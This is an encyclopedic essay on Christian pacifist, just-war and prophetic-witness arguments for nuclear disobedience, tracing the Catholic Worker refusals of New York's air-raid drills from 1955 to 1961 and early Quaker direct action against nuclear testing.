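# Christian pacifist and prophetic-witness justifications for nuclear disobedience

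## Christian pacifism, just war and lawbreaking before 1955

Christian nuclear disobedience is deliberate lawbreaking that Christians opposed to nuclear weapons justify on theological grounds. It became an organised practice in 1955, when a small group of pacifists in New York refused to take shelter during a compulsory air-raid drill. In later decades, other Christians, most of them Catholics and Quakers, trespassed at military bases, withheld taxes and hammered on missile parts. They argued that the bomb was a sin, that people must obey God before the state, and that an act could be right even if it changed nothing. They drew these arguments from much older Christian disputes about war and obedience.

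### Two positions on war

Christian pacifism is the view that following Jesus rules out taking part in war. Its main text is the Sermon on the Mount (Matthew 5–7), where Jesus tells his hearers to love their enemies and turn the other cheek. Pacifists take this as instruction for actual conduct and point out that Jesus followed it himself. When soldiers came to arrest him and Peter drew a sword, Jesus told Peter to put it away. Tertullian, a North African theologian, argued in *On Idolatry*, around the year 200, that Christ disarmed every soldier when he disarmed Peter.

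Other early writers agreed with him. Origen, a third-century theologian, answered the pagan philosopher Celsus, who had complained that Christians shirked military service. Origen did not dispute the charge, but replied that Christians helped the emperor in other ways (Ancient Rome Live, *Christians and the Roman Army*). The historian Roland Bainton concluded in 1960 that no known Christian author before the emperor Constantine approved of Christians fighting (quoted in Muehlenberg 2007, *Were the Early Christians Pacifists*). Bainton added that some Christians served anyway and that the church still gave them communion.

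Historians disagree about how much this proves. The evangelical theologian Ronald Sider compares two recent books. In one, Peter Leithart suggests that Tertullian and Origen may have been an articulate minority. In the other, George Kalantzis maintains that the surviving sources do not support such claims. Those who share Leithart's view can also cite the soldiers who convert in the New Testament, and an essay from the Theopolis Institute argues for giving these converts more weight. Later pacifists could accept most of this, since they chiefly needed the support of the early Christian writers, who largely agreed with them.

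After Constantine legalised Christianity in 313, pacifism became a minority view. The Mennonites and other Anabaptists revived it in the sixteenth century, followed by the Quakers in the seventeenth and the Church of the Brethren in the eighteenth. These groups are now known as the historic peace churches.

Most Christians came to hold some form of just war theory, which permits war only under set conditions. Its usual starting point is Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops reconstructs his reasoning in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983). In its account, a Christian must not harm a neighbour, even a hostile one, but if an enemy attacks innocent people, love for the victims requires someone to restrain the attacker, by lethal force if necessary. Augustine required a just cause, a legitimate authority and a right intention, and Thomas Aquinas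 adopted all three conditions in the thirteenth century, according to the encyclopedia article *War, Morality of*.

Later theologians added to the list. In the bishops' version, a government may go to war only to meet a real and certain danger, and only if its side of the dispute is strong enough to justify killing. It must also have exhausted every peaceful alternative and have a reasonable prospect of success, and the good it expects must be in proportion to the damage. Once the fighting starts, each operation must also be proportionate, and the rule of civilian immunity forbids direct attacks on civilians without exception.

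In 1945 this was the ordinary teaching of the Catholic Church. Catholic doctrine did not explicitly allow for pacifism until the 1960s. In 2026 Pope Leo XIV went further and called just war theory "now outdated". Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026) disputes that phrase at length.

### A city with a military target inside it

Civilian immunity would forbid nearly all modern warfare if it covered every civilian death. Catholic moralists avoid that result with the principle of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard Catholic formulation from 1949. Under it, an act with one good and one bad effect is permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one,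 and the good is weighty enough to justify allowing the harm.

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a munitions factory on the edge of a city. The crews aim at the factory as carefully as they can, but they know some bombs will hit the houses beside it. In a just war, destroying the factory is not wrong in itself. The neighbours' deaths are neither the commander's aim nor his means, because the raid would work just as well if they were all away that night, and he would be pleased to learn that they were. He may therefore order the raid if the factory matters enough to outweigh the likely loss of life. The Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1956) uses almost the same case in *Mr. Truman's Degree* and agrees that such killing is not murder, although she adds that carelessness about the risk to civilians can make it murder.

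If bomber crews cannot find a factory in the dark, their commander may order them to burn down the district or the whole city. Britain adopted roughly this policy in 1942, and in *The Morality of Obliteration Bombing* (1944) the American Jesuit John Ford asked whether double effect could justify it. A defender could say that the target was still German industry and that the civilian deaths were incidental. Ford thought this amounted to telling the airman "to let go his bombs, but withhold his intention".

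One of his two replies concerned intention. Allied commanders had ordered the air forces to undermine the morale of the German people, and an official American account openly referred to terror. Civilians fear an air raid because it could kill or injure them, so a commander who intends to terrify them also intends to put them in danger. The commander in the factory case could wish that no one lived nearby, but a commander trying to break civilian morale needs civilians to be there.

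Ford's other reply was about proportion, and he thought it decisive even if he was wrong about intention. He argued that the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people were certain and immediate, while the shortening of the war was a guess on which military experts disagreed. He also warned that once moralists approved the method, every future enemy could claim the same right to use it.

Ford carefully defined who counted as innocent because advocates of total war maintained that a whole population fights. Using employment figures for industrial Massachusetts, he estimated that at least two-thirds of the civilians in such an area had no close connection with the war effort. Anscombe later defined "innocent" in war more sharply as "not harming", which has nothing to do with personal virtue. By her definition, a conscript is harming even while he sleeps in camp, but a farmer is not, even if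 his wheat may end up feeding soldiers.

Hiroshima was the most extreme case of bombing a city. On 9 August 1945 President Truman told radio listeners that the bomb had fallen on "a military base". In his next sentence, which PBS's *The Atomic Option* gives, he said the aim was to avoid killing civilians as far as possible. History Matters' *The World Will Note* points out that Hiroshima did hold the headquarters of an army command, but that civilians outnumbered soldiers by about six to one. Anscombe's answer to this kind of defence is that if a target can be hit only by attacking something much larger that is full of innocent people, whoever attacks it cannot afterwards call their deaths an accident.

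She granted that, given the situation in August 1945, the bombs probably saved a great many lives by making an invasion unnecessary. But she argued that the Allies had helped create that situation by insisting on unconditional surrender, and that killing the innocent as a means to an end was murder however many lives it saved. Someone who thinks the number of lives saved can settle the question will reject this argument. Double effect is also hard to apply in some cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still have no agreed way to tell when a harm is so close to the chosen means that the agent must have intended it. Dropping an atomic bomb on a populated city is easier to judge than most cases, though, and proportionality is a separate requirement.

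Neither Ford nor Anscombe was a pacifist. Anscombe thought pacifism had contributed to indiscriminate killing, because people who learn that all killing is wrong, and then go to war anyway, see no reason to care whom they kill. Ford believed that a just modern war was possible, but to anyone who replied that modern war cannot spare civilians, he answered, "So much the worse for modern war." After 1945 a strict just-war theorist could therefore reach the same verdict on nuclear war as a pacifist.

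Nuclear deterrence, which means preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, came to dominate military planning after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Its defenders hoped never to carry out the threat. Deterrence made the matter harder because just war theory consisted mainly of rules for fighting and contained much less about threats. The USCCB later asked, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?"

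### Obeying the state

Judging a weapon immoral does not settle whether anyone may break the law over it. Christians argue that question mainly from two New Testament passages.

In Romans 13, Paul tells Christians to be subject to the governing authorities, because God has instituted them. The ruler "does not bear the sword in vain", he writes, and serves God by punishing wrongdoers. In Acts 5, the apostles keep teaching about Jesus after the council in Jerusalem has forbidden it. When the council summons them, Peter answers, "We must obey God rather than men." The council has them flogged, and they return to preaching.

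Just-war Christians take Romans 13 as the general rule. Aquinas cites its verse about the sword to show that rulers may wage war and private persons may not. Acts 5:29 makes an exception when a ruler commands a sin, but on this view citizens should be slow to claim it. Ford, for example, held that nobody may carry out an intrinsically wrong order, and he was sure that obliteration bombing was wrong. Yet he advised priests to absolve a bombardier who felt forced to take part, unless the man was convinced that it was immoral. Ford reasoned that the church had not ruled on the matter, and that until it did the presumption favoured the authorities.

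Pacifists read Romans 13 alongside Romans 12, where Paul tells Christians to bless their persecutors and leave vengeance to God. On this reading, God gives rulers the task of vengeance that Paul has just forbidden to Christians. Anabaptist Faith's *Early Church Fathers on War, Violence, and Pacifism* finds a similar view among church leaders before 313, who ruled out violence for believers while accepting that governments would use it. Many pacifists also stress that Paul wrote "be subject", not "obey". A Christian who refuses an order and then goes quietly to prison has disobeyed the state without denying its authority, which is one reason religious protesters so often wait for the police.

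Acts 5:29 works best as a defence of refusal, such as an airman's refusal to bomb a city. It gives less support to a civilian who climbs the fence of a bomber base, because the law against trespass does not require anyone to sin. The civilian needs a further argument, for instance that silence would make a citizen complicit, or that God has called him or her to act.

### Witness and disobedience

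The Hebrew prophets offered one such argument. Prophetic witness means publicly naming a wrong and calling for repentance, whether or not anyone listens. The prophets aimed much of their criticism at kings and how they sought national security. The USCCB recalls that Isaiah and Jeremiah condemned leaders who relied on their own strength or on alliances instead of on God.

The prophets sometimes acted out their message, in what biblical scholars call a sign-act. In chapter 19 of Jeremiah, the prophet buys a clay jar, leads some of the elders and priests to a valley outside Jerusalem, and smashes it in front of them. He announces that God will break the city in the same way. He repeats the warning in the temple court, where the priest in charge has him beaten and locked in the stocks. Jeremiah breaks the jar because God has told him to, not because he expects it to avert the disaster.

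Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent, deliberate lawbreaking on grounds of conscience or to change law or policy. It overlaps with prophetic witness, but a prophet can speak without breaking the law, and people without religious beliefs can commit civil disobedience. It also differs from conscientious objection where the law exempts objectors. In 1940 eight students at Union Theological Seminary in New York, who could have had exemptions as future ministers, refused even to register for the draft and went to prison. Most Christian lawbreaking over war before 1955 was, like theirs, a refusal to do something the state required.

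### Catholic Workers, Quakers and Pax Christi

Dorothy Day, a journalist and convert to Catholicism, and Peter Maurin, a French-born labourer and teacher, founded the Catholic Worker in New York in 1933. It began as a penny newspaper and soon grew to include a network of houses where volunteers lived with the poor. Its members practised the works of mercy, such as feeding the hungry and sheltering the homeless, and Day regarded war as their direct opposite. She kept the paper pacifist through the Second World War, and it lost many readers as a result. The movement had no official standing in the church and spoke for very few Catholics.

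The Quakers, or Religious Society of Friends, had a much longer record. They began in England around 1650, and a decade later they renounced all fighting with outward weapons in a declaration to Charles II. English courts jailed thousands of them for holding illegal worship meetings and refusing oaths. Quakers have no creed, and many meetings have no clergy. They believe that God can guide any person directly, so they give great weight to a member's inward conviction, and the group has to find ways to test it.

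Pax Christi, the Catholic peace movement, began as a crusade of prayer for Germany. Pax Christi International's *Our History* says the teacher Marthe Dortel-Claudot and Bishop Pierre-Marie Théas, whom the Gestapo had arrested during the war, launched it on 13 March 1945 in Montauban, in southern France. Mabille (2025), in *The Origins of the Pax Christi International Movement*, dates it to 1944 and gives its original name, which was less conciliatory, as a crusade of prayers for Germany's "conversion". It became a peace movement over the next few years. The American section, which matters most for the history of nuclear protest, was not founded until the 1970s.

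### Dorothy Day on Hiroshima

Most American Catholics approved of the atomic bombings, according to the Catholic Textbook Project, but the lay Catholic magazine Commonweal called Hiroshima and Nagasaki "names for American guilt and shame". Quakers in North Carolina, whose statement appears in UNC Libraries' *As WWII ends, Quakers look back in sorrow*, said they bowed "in penitence" for their own part in causing the war.

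Day responded in *We Go on Record*, on the front page of the September 1945 *Catholic Worker* (Day, 1945). The article starts from a newspaper report that Truman had been "jubilant" as he went from table to table on his ship with the news. Day contrasts the word with the psalm's Latin, *Jubilate Deo* ("rejoice in God"), and continues, "We have killed 318,000 Japanese." She understood that figure to be Hiroshima's population, and it is far too high as a count of the dead. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Wellerstein (2020) finds that estimates for Hiroshima cluster around 70,000, from American studies in the 1940s, and 140,000, from a re-examination in 1977.

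Day deliberately writes "we", spreading the guilt beyond the president to the scientists, whom she calls murderers, and to army officers, industrialists and the great universities, "Notre Dame included". She imagines New Yorkers breathing in the dust of the dead. She mentions the chapel beside the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers made material for the bomb, and a report that the scientists prayed before the test in the desert. She contrasts the makers of the weapon, who have "created destruction", with God the creator, who holds their lives in his hands as well.

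Unlike Ford, Day never asks what the bomb was aimed at or whether it shortened the war. She writes that people were wondering what the Pope would think, but that Christ had already given judgement. When James and John wanted to call down fire from heaven on a village that had turned them away, he rebuked them and said he had come to save. He had also said that whatever people do to the least of his brethren they do to him, in the passage from which Christians draw most of the works of mercy. A reader who shares Day's faith will find this argument very hard to answer. It is much less persuasive to anyone who does not, or to a Christian who thinks a government has duties that the disciples did not.

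The editorial did not ask readers to break any law or take any other specific action. When the paper reprinted it in 1975, the editors added an introduction that urged resistance and recommended refusing to pay war taxes as one immediate form of it.

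## Catholic Workers refuse New York's air-raid drills, 1955–1961

The Federal Civil Defense Administration ran Operation Alert, a yearly rehearsal for nuclear war. Sirens sounded in more than sixty American cities, and people had to stay under cover for about fifteen minutes while police and wardens cleared the streets. Willever (2020), in *Protesting “For Conscience’ Sake”*, dates these compulsory drills to 1955–1961. For the first of these, on 15 June 1955, officials imagined a five-megaton hydrogen bomb exploding over Brooklyn. The hypothetical death toll in New York was 2,991,280, according to Arthur Brown's *What Happened on June 15?*, a pamphlet from the committee that defended the people who refused to take part.

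Pacifists in Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia also stayed outdoors that day, and officials there left them alone. In New York, however, the State Defense Emergency Act of 1951 made it a misdemeanour to disobey an official order about civilian conduct, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $500 fine.

Ammon Hennacy, an editor of the *Catholic Worker* who had gone to prison as a conscientious objector in the First World War, read about the penalty in a newspaper that spring. In *How We Defeated Compulsory Air Raid Drills in New York City*, he recalls telephoning Dorothy Day to say they must get ready to disobey. At her suggestion he recruited other pacifists, mainly from the War Resisters League, which had religious and non-religious members, and the religious Fellowship of Reconciliation. He also mailed the protesters' leaflet to the police and the FBI.

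The protesters sat down on benches in City Hall Park and stayed there when the sirens started. "That was all there was to it," Day (1955) wrote in *Where Are the Poor?*. Police took them away in a van. Late that night a magistrate, Louis Kaplan, told them that three million people had theoretically died in the raid and that they were the murderers. He set bail at $1,500 each, for an offence for which bail was usually about $50.

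Accounts of the day differ on the number of people involved, from 26 to 30. Brown's pamphlet names 28 defendants. Police also picked up Rocco Parilli, a bootblack who had gone to get a drink of water, which makes 29, so Day's total of thirty looks like a mistake. Wakefield's *Voices of Conscience*, written for a magazine in 1956, gives the number on trial as 26. A fundraising letter of July 1955, printed with the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Price of Non-Conformity* (1955), also has 26 names. It omits Judith Beck and Richard Kern from Brown's list, probably because their charges were among those the court dismissed. None of these lists explains the figure of 27 that PBS and Willever give.

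The refusals continued until the drills ended. The table draws on Hennacy's account, Forest's *Refusing to Take Shelter*, and Day's articles, and gives both figures where they disagree.

| Drill | Numbers | Pleas and sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 1955 | 28 arrests, plus Parilli | 7 guilty, 19 not guilty; suspended sentences |
| 20 July 1956 | 19 arrests | 7 guilty, 11 not guilty; five days in jail, or a fine |
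| 12 July 1957 | 10 or 12 arrests | 30 days in jail |
| 6 May 1958 | 9 arrests | suspended sentences |
| 17 April 1959 | 14 or 19 arrests | 10 or 15 days for repeat offenders; first offenders freed |
| 3 May 1960 | about 1,000 present, 25 or 26 arrests | five days in jail |
| 28 April 1961 | 2,000 to 2,500 present, about 40 arrests | jail |

Hennacy later remembered the 1957 sentence as 50 days, but the headline in The Catholic Worker (1957) gave 30. Day served 25, with time off for good behaviour.

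### The leaflet: a drill for the mind

Before the first drill, Hennacy read a television crew a statement invoking St Peter, who obeyed God rather than men. But New York had only ordered people into cellars and subway stations, and few Christians would consider obeying that order a sin.

The Catholic Workers explained their refusal in a leaflet, which the Zinn Education Project's *June 15, 1955* reprints in part. They would not obey an order "to pretend, to evacuate, to hide". They argued that the government knew there was no defence in atomic warfare, so the drill had to be a military act, intended "to instill fear, to prepare the collective mind for war". If so, a pacifist who took shelter was taking part in a war effort, much as he would by reporting for the draft.

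This reading had some official support. Brown quotes a 1950 report in which the House Armed Services Committee rejected evacuation because factories could not move, so the workers would have to stay too and be "ready to fight back". The claim that there was no defence at all is weaker. In the officials' own scenario for 1955, survival in Manhattan, Brooklyn and Queens would have been almost a fluke, but people in the Bronx and Staten Island had a fairly good chance, and a cellar might have helped some of them.

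A. J. Muste, a minister and the main witness for the defence, told the court that in a real raid pacifists would do everything they could to save lives, but outside the military machine. His argument did not depend on shelters being useless. Brown adds the precedent of British Quakers, who refused to join civil defence before the Second World War but organised their own fire-fighting and relief units when the bombing began.

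### Penance for Hiroshima

Day gave a different reason in a statement for the newsreel cameras, calling the refusal "an act of public penance" for Americans having been the first to drop the atom bomb. She added that the protesters were acting as individual Catholics, not on behalf of the Church.

In Catholic practice, a sinner confesses, receives absolution and performs a penance to help repair the wrong. Day thought the country had done none of this. A notice in *The Catholic Worker* (1956) complained that nobody had confessed the bombings as a sin or atoned for them, while the making and testing of weapons went on. It credited the point about confession to the *Pilot*, Boston's diocesan newspaper.

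Day condemned the bomb within weeks of its use, but she wrote "we" when discussing it in 1945, and she still included herself in the 1957 leaflet, which Forest quotes. She wrote of her country, "We are a part of it, we are responsible too." She could offer going to jail on the country's behalf. In the Catholic Worker's *C. W. Editors Arrested In Air Raid Drill* (1956), she describes the protest as a willingness to lose one's freedom and to suffer disgrace among people who could not understand it.

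Penance explains very well why Day wanted the punishment. "We were, frankly, hoping for jail," she told readers after the 1957 sentence. It is less clear that penance justifies breaking this law, or any law, because it can be done legally. In August 1956, for example, Hennacy marked the eleven years since Hiroshima by living on water for eleven days and picketing the Customs House. Day needed the argument about war preparation to show that obeying the drill was wrong. Penance gave the arrest and the jail term a meaning whether or not they persuaded anyone.

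Once in jail, she also came to regard serving a sentence as a way of visiting prisoners, a work of mercy that the authorities made nearly impossible for outsiders. The Catholic Worker's *Vocation to Prison* (1957) is mostly about the other women in the jail: the noise, the crowded cells, and the addicts left to go through withdrawal without treatment.

### Hennacy's Christian anarchism

Hennacy's objection went beyond air-raid drills. In an essay that ran in the same issue as Day's account of the arrests, he argued that a Christian should have nothing to do with the state. He started from the story of the woman caught in adultery, where Jesus tells her accusers that whoever is without sin may throw the first stone. Hennacy argued that a citizen who votes for a lawmaker or serves on a jury is asking judges, jailers and hangmen to throw the stone for him.

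He used Tolstoy's image of a swarm of bees to explain how a few people's refusal could bring change. The swarm hangs uselessly in a tree until a few bees on the outside notice a hive and fly to it, which frees the next few to follow. He compared people who refused the draft, income tax or the air-raid shelter to the first bees to leave.

Hennacy's argument applied to far more than the drill. If he was right, he would have been no more obliged to obey a sensible civil defence law with good shelters, and he would have had equal reason to refuse jury service. Not all his colleagues agreed. Robert Ludlow, another writer for the paper, had stopped calling himself an anarchist. In that issue he argued that a government that violates a natural right loses its claim to obedience in that area, and that if it does so persistently, people should seek to overthrow it peacefully and establish a better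 one. Day preferred "personalist" to "anarchist", though Hennacy insisted that the words meant the same thing.

### Guilty and not guilty

Seven of the 1955 defendants, including Day and Hennacy, pleaded guilty, though they did not think they had done anything morally wrong. They said they had broken a man-made law to obey God's, and they did not want lawyers' technicalities to obscure this. Hennacy stressed that they were not asking for mercy, since they intended to do it again. In their court statement, quoted in Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests* (2009), they put loyalty to God first, even if that meant disobeying or subverting the "coercive State". Wakefield adds that these "Catholic Anarchists" thought a change in the law would not address the real problem.

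The other nineteen wanted to test the law. Their lawyers argued that it violated freedom of religion, speech and petition, and that New York had enforced it unequally, because some 20,000 baseball fans had sat through the drill in Yankee Stadium without being arrested. Ralph DiGia of the War Resisters League had a particular stake in the case because his objections were ethical and humanitarian, and American law recognised conscientious objection to war only on religious grounds. A favourable ruling might have widened the legal meaning of conscience to include people like him.

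Several Catholics pleaded not guilty, so the two groups were not simply religious and secular. Hennacy did not object to lawsuits in principle. He had let the American Civil Liberties Union appeal his conviction for selling newspapers in the street because nobody else had challenged that rule, but there were plenty of others to challenge the air-raid drills.

Bushel, the magistrate who tried the protesters, held in *People v. Parilli* that the Constitution protects religious belief absolutely but leaves conduct open to regulation, and that City Hall Park during a drill was "hardly an appropriate place" for a protest against war. In *People v. Peck* (1959), New York's highest court upheld the convictions from 1955 and 1956 by four votes to three. The majority rejected the leaflet's central claim and called the drill a purely defensive measure, like a lifeboat drill at sea or a fire drill in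 a school. The three dissenters thought a magistrate had no power to try the case, and described the constitutional question as close and difficult. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Peck v. New York* (1961), with only William O. Douglas in favour of hearing it.

The comparison with a lifeboat is central to the dispute. People practise with lifeboats because lifeboats save lives, not to make shipwreck seem acceptable. Whether Operation Alert was similar depended on how many people a subway station would save from a hydrogen bomb, which the judges did not discuss.

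### Catholic critics and Day's replies

On the Sunday before the first drill, a message read at St Patrick's Cathedral asked all Catholics to take part. After the arrests, the diocesan *Catholic News* accused the protesters of presumptuous "private interpretation", arguing that the Church had always supported just wars and provided chaplains for armies. Hennacy replied that no definite teaching obliged a Catholic to be a soldier or support a war. In 1956 Day acknowledged that Catholics had no pacifist tradition like the Quakers'. She appealed instead to Joan of Arc, who had followed her conscience against bishops.

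Several Catholic judges lectured them as well. In 1957 the judge told Day to read the Bible and called the defendants "a heartless bunch of individuals who breathe contempt". In 1959 the judge reminded them to render unto Caesar what was Caesar's, and Hennacy answered that Caesar was getting too much. Bushel had been friendlier to Day, if not to her co-defendants. He told her he was sorry she had pleaded guilty, because he would have found a way to acquit her.

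The most searching criticism came from the *Witness*, the diocesan paper of Dubuque, Iowa. Its editorial writer could see why a pacifist would picket a bomb test or refuse to pay for weapons, but argued that a drill was supposed to save lives, so disobeying it was, to put it mildly, "irrelevant".

Day took this seriously enough to blame herself for having been unclear. In the Catholic Worker's *Clarification* (1957), she first objected to the compulsion. The state already conscripted young men, and now it was ordering women and children to join in war games. She added that the drill was a woman's only chance to refuse, because women were not drafted. She repeated that the protesters were doing penance. She then gave her colleague Charles Butterworth's argument that by accepting suffering without resistance, they were showing the government how it might treat other countries. A Christian government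 that did the same, even under threat of bombing, would have to disarm completely, and peace would begin there. She asked whether this was a wild, utopian dream, and replied that the popes had said individuals and governments could not have separate moralities.

Butterworth's argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a government must protect its people, and it does not fully answer the *Witness*'s point that sheltering harms nobody. Day had come closer to an answer in February, when she wrote in the Catholic Worker's *On Pilgrimage* (1957) that drills were part of a calculated plan to make people fear an enemy whom Christ had told them to love, and that "silence means consent". By her account, the harm was that the public learned this fear from the drills, and everyone who went quietly indoors helped to teach it.

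### The crowds of 1960 and 1961

Until 1960 the protests were small enough that police could fit all the protesters into a few vans. On 3 May 1960 about a thousand people came to City Hall Park, and some 500 stayed in the park when the sirens sounded, laughing at the order to take shelter. Police arrested about two dozen, mostly young people, and passed over Day and Hennacy.

Hennacy gave most of the credit for this to Janice Smith, a young married woman who brought scores of others with baby carriages. Mary Sharmat was another leader. They worked through the Civil Defense Protest Committee. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Civil Defense Protest Committee Collected Records* show that this was the 1955 defence committee under a new name. SANE, a mainstream group that campaigned against nuclear testing, also held protests.

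The newcomers mostly argued that hiding indoors would not save anyone from a direct hit, so the government was misleading people. They did not have to be pacifists or feel guilt about Hiroshima to join. The historian Dee Garrison, whom Willever quotes, calls the drill a cause "that thousands could support for a day", with no political tests for joining. Day had used the practical argument herself in 1956, when she called the law unreasonable because there was admittedly no shelter, and in 1960 it became the main argument.

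Students took up the protest on their own campuses. About 500 sat on the library steps at Columbia. At Drew University in New Jersey, in a case Willever studied in detail, six refused to take part in the drill, and police arrested them a few days later. All six had religious ties: three were seminarians, one a minister, one a doctoral student in theology and one a Quaker. Yet the minister, Theodore Olson, carried a sign quoting the state governor's description of the shelter programme as "a cruel deception". Robert Goff, the theology student, recalled objecting to the illusion that anyone could be safe in a nuclear war. Religious people could evidently refuse for practical reasons, which were easier to share with everyone else.

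At least 2,000 people gathered at City Hall Park on 28 April 1961. People also demonstrated in six other states. Day missed the protests because she was on a speaking tour. The government held no compulsory drill in 1962.

"We had won," Hennacy wrote. The protesters had certainly made the law very hard to enforce, since police were arresting only two dozen people out of 500. It also helped that respectable opinion had turned against the drills. After the 1960 drill, the conservative *New York World-Telegram* called it futile unless the enemy planned to drop marshmallow puffs. Many Americans had doubted the official advice for years as they learned more about fallout and the hydrogen bomb, and these doubts might have ended the drills without any sit-ins.

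The small group of the 1950s probably mattered most as a starting point. They had established where and how to protest, kept a committee going, and shown that a refuser could expect days or weeks in jail rather than the full year. But their numbers hardly grew in five years, and in 1958 they were down to nine. The crowds came when mothers and students could join on the simpler ground that the drills were pointless. Day had been willing to refuse whether or not it worked, trusting God to multiply small acts as Jesus had multiplied the loaves and fishes. The end of the drills gave her little of what she had asked for, since the country kept its bombs and had still not repented of Hiroshima.

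## Quakers turn to direct action and test the call to break the law, 1955–1965

When a diocesan newspaper accused the air-raid protesters of "private interpretation", Dorothy Day could not point to any Catholic body that had examined and approved her decision. Quakers, who call themselves Friends, were better placed because they had renounced war three centuries earlier and had a procedure for questioning a member who felt called to do something unusual. In the late 1950s, some American Friends concluded that opposing nuclear weapons might mean breaking the law, which strained both their commitment to rejecting war and the procedure.

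### The peace testimony

A testimony, in Quaker usage, is a conviction Friends share and try to live by. The classic statement of the peace testimony is the 1660 declaration to Charles II, and The Friend's *The Peace Testimony of the Religious Society of Friends* reprints its main passage. The signatories were certain that the spirit of Christ "will never move us to fight and war against any man". They were also in danger, and in the long title of *A Declaration from the harmless and innocent people of God, called Quakers* they stated that they wanted to clear themselves of a recent plot. An article in Friends Journal, an American Quaker magazine, argues that this was not an antiwar statement, because the signatories were explaining what God's chosen people could not do. On that reading, Friends promised not to fight but said little about whether the king could.

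Twentieth-century Friends relied more on the phrase "that of God in every one", from their founder, George Fox. If something of God is present in every person, nobody may treat a human life as expendable for any purpose, and that rule applies to governments as well as Quakers. It also follows that a protester should treat a guard or a bomber pilot as someone whose conscience may respond.

John Woolman, a tailor and Quaker minister in colonial New Jersey, extended the testimony. According to the Satyagraha Foundation's *The Quaker John Woolman on War Tax Resistance*, Friends had refused taxes levied explicitly for war but had kept paying general taxes, even when much of the money went to the military. In 1755 Woolman had "a scruple which I never could get over" about paying, a passage that Quakers in Britain include in their book of discipline. He knew that upright men paid, but he believed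 that God required him to let officials seize his goods rather than hand over the money. Woolman objected to helping others fight, even though nobody had ordered him to fight, and anyone who objects to a weapon that the government builds with public money is in much the same position.

### *Speak Truth to Power*

In April 1955, about two months before the first arrests in City Hall Park, the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker relief and peace organisation, published *Speak Truth to Power*, a pamphlet that made a political argument for these old convictions. Its list of thirteen drafters included A. J. Muste, who testified for the air-raid protesters, but omitted Bayard Rustin, a Black Quaker organiser and one of the pamphlet's principal authors. AFSC restored his name in 2010.

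Three earlier AFSC reports had accepted American reliance on military power and suggested ways to reduce tension. Ingle (1985), in a retrospective also called *Speak Truth to Power*, thinks that approach was bound to fail because Friends accepted the Cold Warriors' premises while arguing for a different conclusion. This time the drafters challenged those premises. Most Americans, they wrote, believed that the country could build up its arms and work for peace at once, and that only violence or the threat of it could stop Soviet communism. The drafters replied that military needs prevail whenever the two aims conflict. For example, the United States sided with colonial powers for strategic reasons, and it kept rearming while discussing disarmament, which made agreement harder.

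The drafters concluded that somebody had to give up violence unconditionally. They did not expect everyone to do so, but thought a committed minority could shift the range of public debate. They cited the men who refused military service in the First World War, when the law made little provision for them. By the Second World War, Congress had explicitly recognised conscientious objection. The drafters thought that if such a minority kept growing, the country might eventually disarm, alone if necessary, and meet any invader with mass non-cooperation and good will towards individual soldiers.

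The drafters gave Thomas Garrett as an example of lawbreaking. Garrett, a Delaware Quaker, sheltered people escaping from slavery until a court's fines ruined him. He told the judge that he had not a dollar left, and that anyone who knew a fugitive in need of a friend should send him to Thomas Garrett. The drafters admitted that this looked foolish at the time, but they argued that civil disobedience had always been politically relevant because such examples shake people.

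Some of their evidence is poor. They cite the East German uprising of 1953, in which a group of Russian soldiers refused to fire on demonstrators, as a sign of what nonviolence might do against Soviet power. Soviet forces crushed that uprising, and dozens of people died. The last chapter also fits poorly with the rest. After arguing for sixty pages that nonviolence is practical, the drafters turn to what they call the politics of eternity, which asks readers to be ready to bear witness even if it doesn't work. In it, a person finally says, "Here I stand. Regardless of relevance or consequence, I can do no other."

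Ingle calls the pamphlet's immediate influence minimal and gives a print run of 25,000, but that was only the first printing. AFSC had printed 90,000 copies by February 1961. The scholarly article *Hot pacifism and cold war* (2009) ranks it among the twentieth century's most important pacifist statements, and the bibliography at civilresistance.info credits it with influencing radical direct actionists in America and Britain. It probably mattered more to a few thousand committed readers than to the public.

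### From petition to trespass

Direct action means opposing a wrong in person, through refusal, obstruction or intervention, instead of petitioning others to act. Lawrence Scott, a Quaker who ran AFSC's peace education in Chicago, moved from petitioning to direct action in the spring of 1957. According to the University of Pennsylvania, he reduced his AFSC work to half-time to coordinate Peacemakers, a radical pacifist group, and his efforts against nuclear testing led to both SANE and Non-Violent Action Against Nuclear Weapons. The latter soon became the Committee for Nonviolent Action, which TriCollege Libraries' *Non-Violent Action Against Nuclear Weapons (Organization). Nevada Project* describes as one of the first American peace groups to concentrate on direct action.

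Scott felt that AFSC took too little action, according to a former housemate's recollections in Western Friend's *Revolutionary Nonviolence*. Analyst News describes him as one of a group who saw the arms race as a system too big to attack all at once, and compares their approach with that of the civil rights organisers who picked out segregated buses as a weak point. Nuclear tests were a plausible weak point because they happened at known places and times and the fallout reached everybody.

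On 6–7 August 1957, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, officers arrested eleven people for trying to enter the Nevada test site. In 1958 the Coast Guard twice stopped the ketch *Golden Rule* on its way from Honolulu to the test zone at Eniwetok, and a court jailed the crew for sixty days. A family who had met the crew in harbour sailed their own boat, the *Phoenix*, into the zone instead.

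Albert Bigelow, a former naval commander who had become a Quaker, was among those arrested in Nevada and captained the *Golden Rule*. In his book, quoted in Friends Journal, he wrote that he and his crew were not telling people what to think, only "that there is a NEED to think". He had not set out to break the law at sea. Common Dreams (2014) recounts that the crew expected to risk their lives on the open ocean, but that nothing forbade them to sail until a federal judge issued an order against them the day before they were due to leave Honolulu. The order offended Bigelow as a sailor because he thought it violated the freedom of the seas, so he had a legal grievance as well as a religious one.

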